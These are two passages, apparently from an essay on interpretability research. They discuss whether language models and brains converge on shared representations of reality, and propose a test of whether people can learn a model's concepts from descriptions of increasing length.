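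Comparing models with brains would give more direct evidence about people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains are both approaching the same picture of reality, larger and more capable models should match brain activity better. If the match improved even for models trained without human text or pictures, that would be especially good evidence of this convergence, because shared data could not explain it.

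Researchers could test whether people can learn a particular concept by measuring how much each extra word of description helps. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests a similar test for summaries, asking how much each added dimension improves prediction. A translator would describe a concept in 25, 50, 100 and 200 words, and readers would use each version to sort new positions, with the correct answers computed from the concept vector. If readers reached 90% accuracy with 50 words and gained little from more, the concept would have a short description that people can use. The pessimists' case would be strongest if readers gained only a few points each time the length doubled and remained far behind after months of teaching, while a second network learned the same concept from a few dozen examples.
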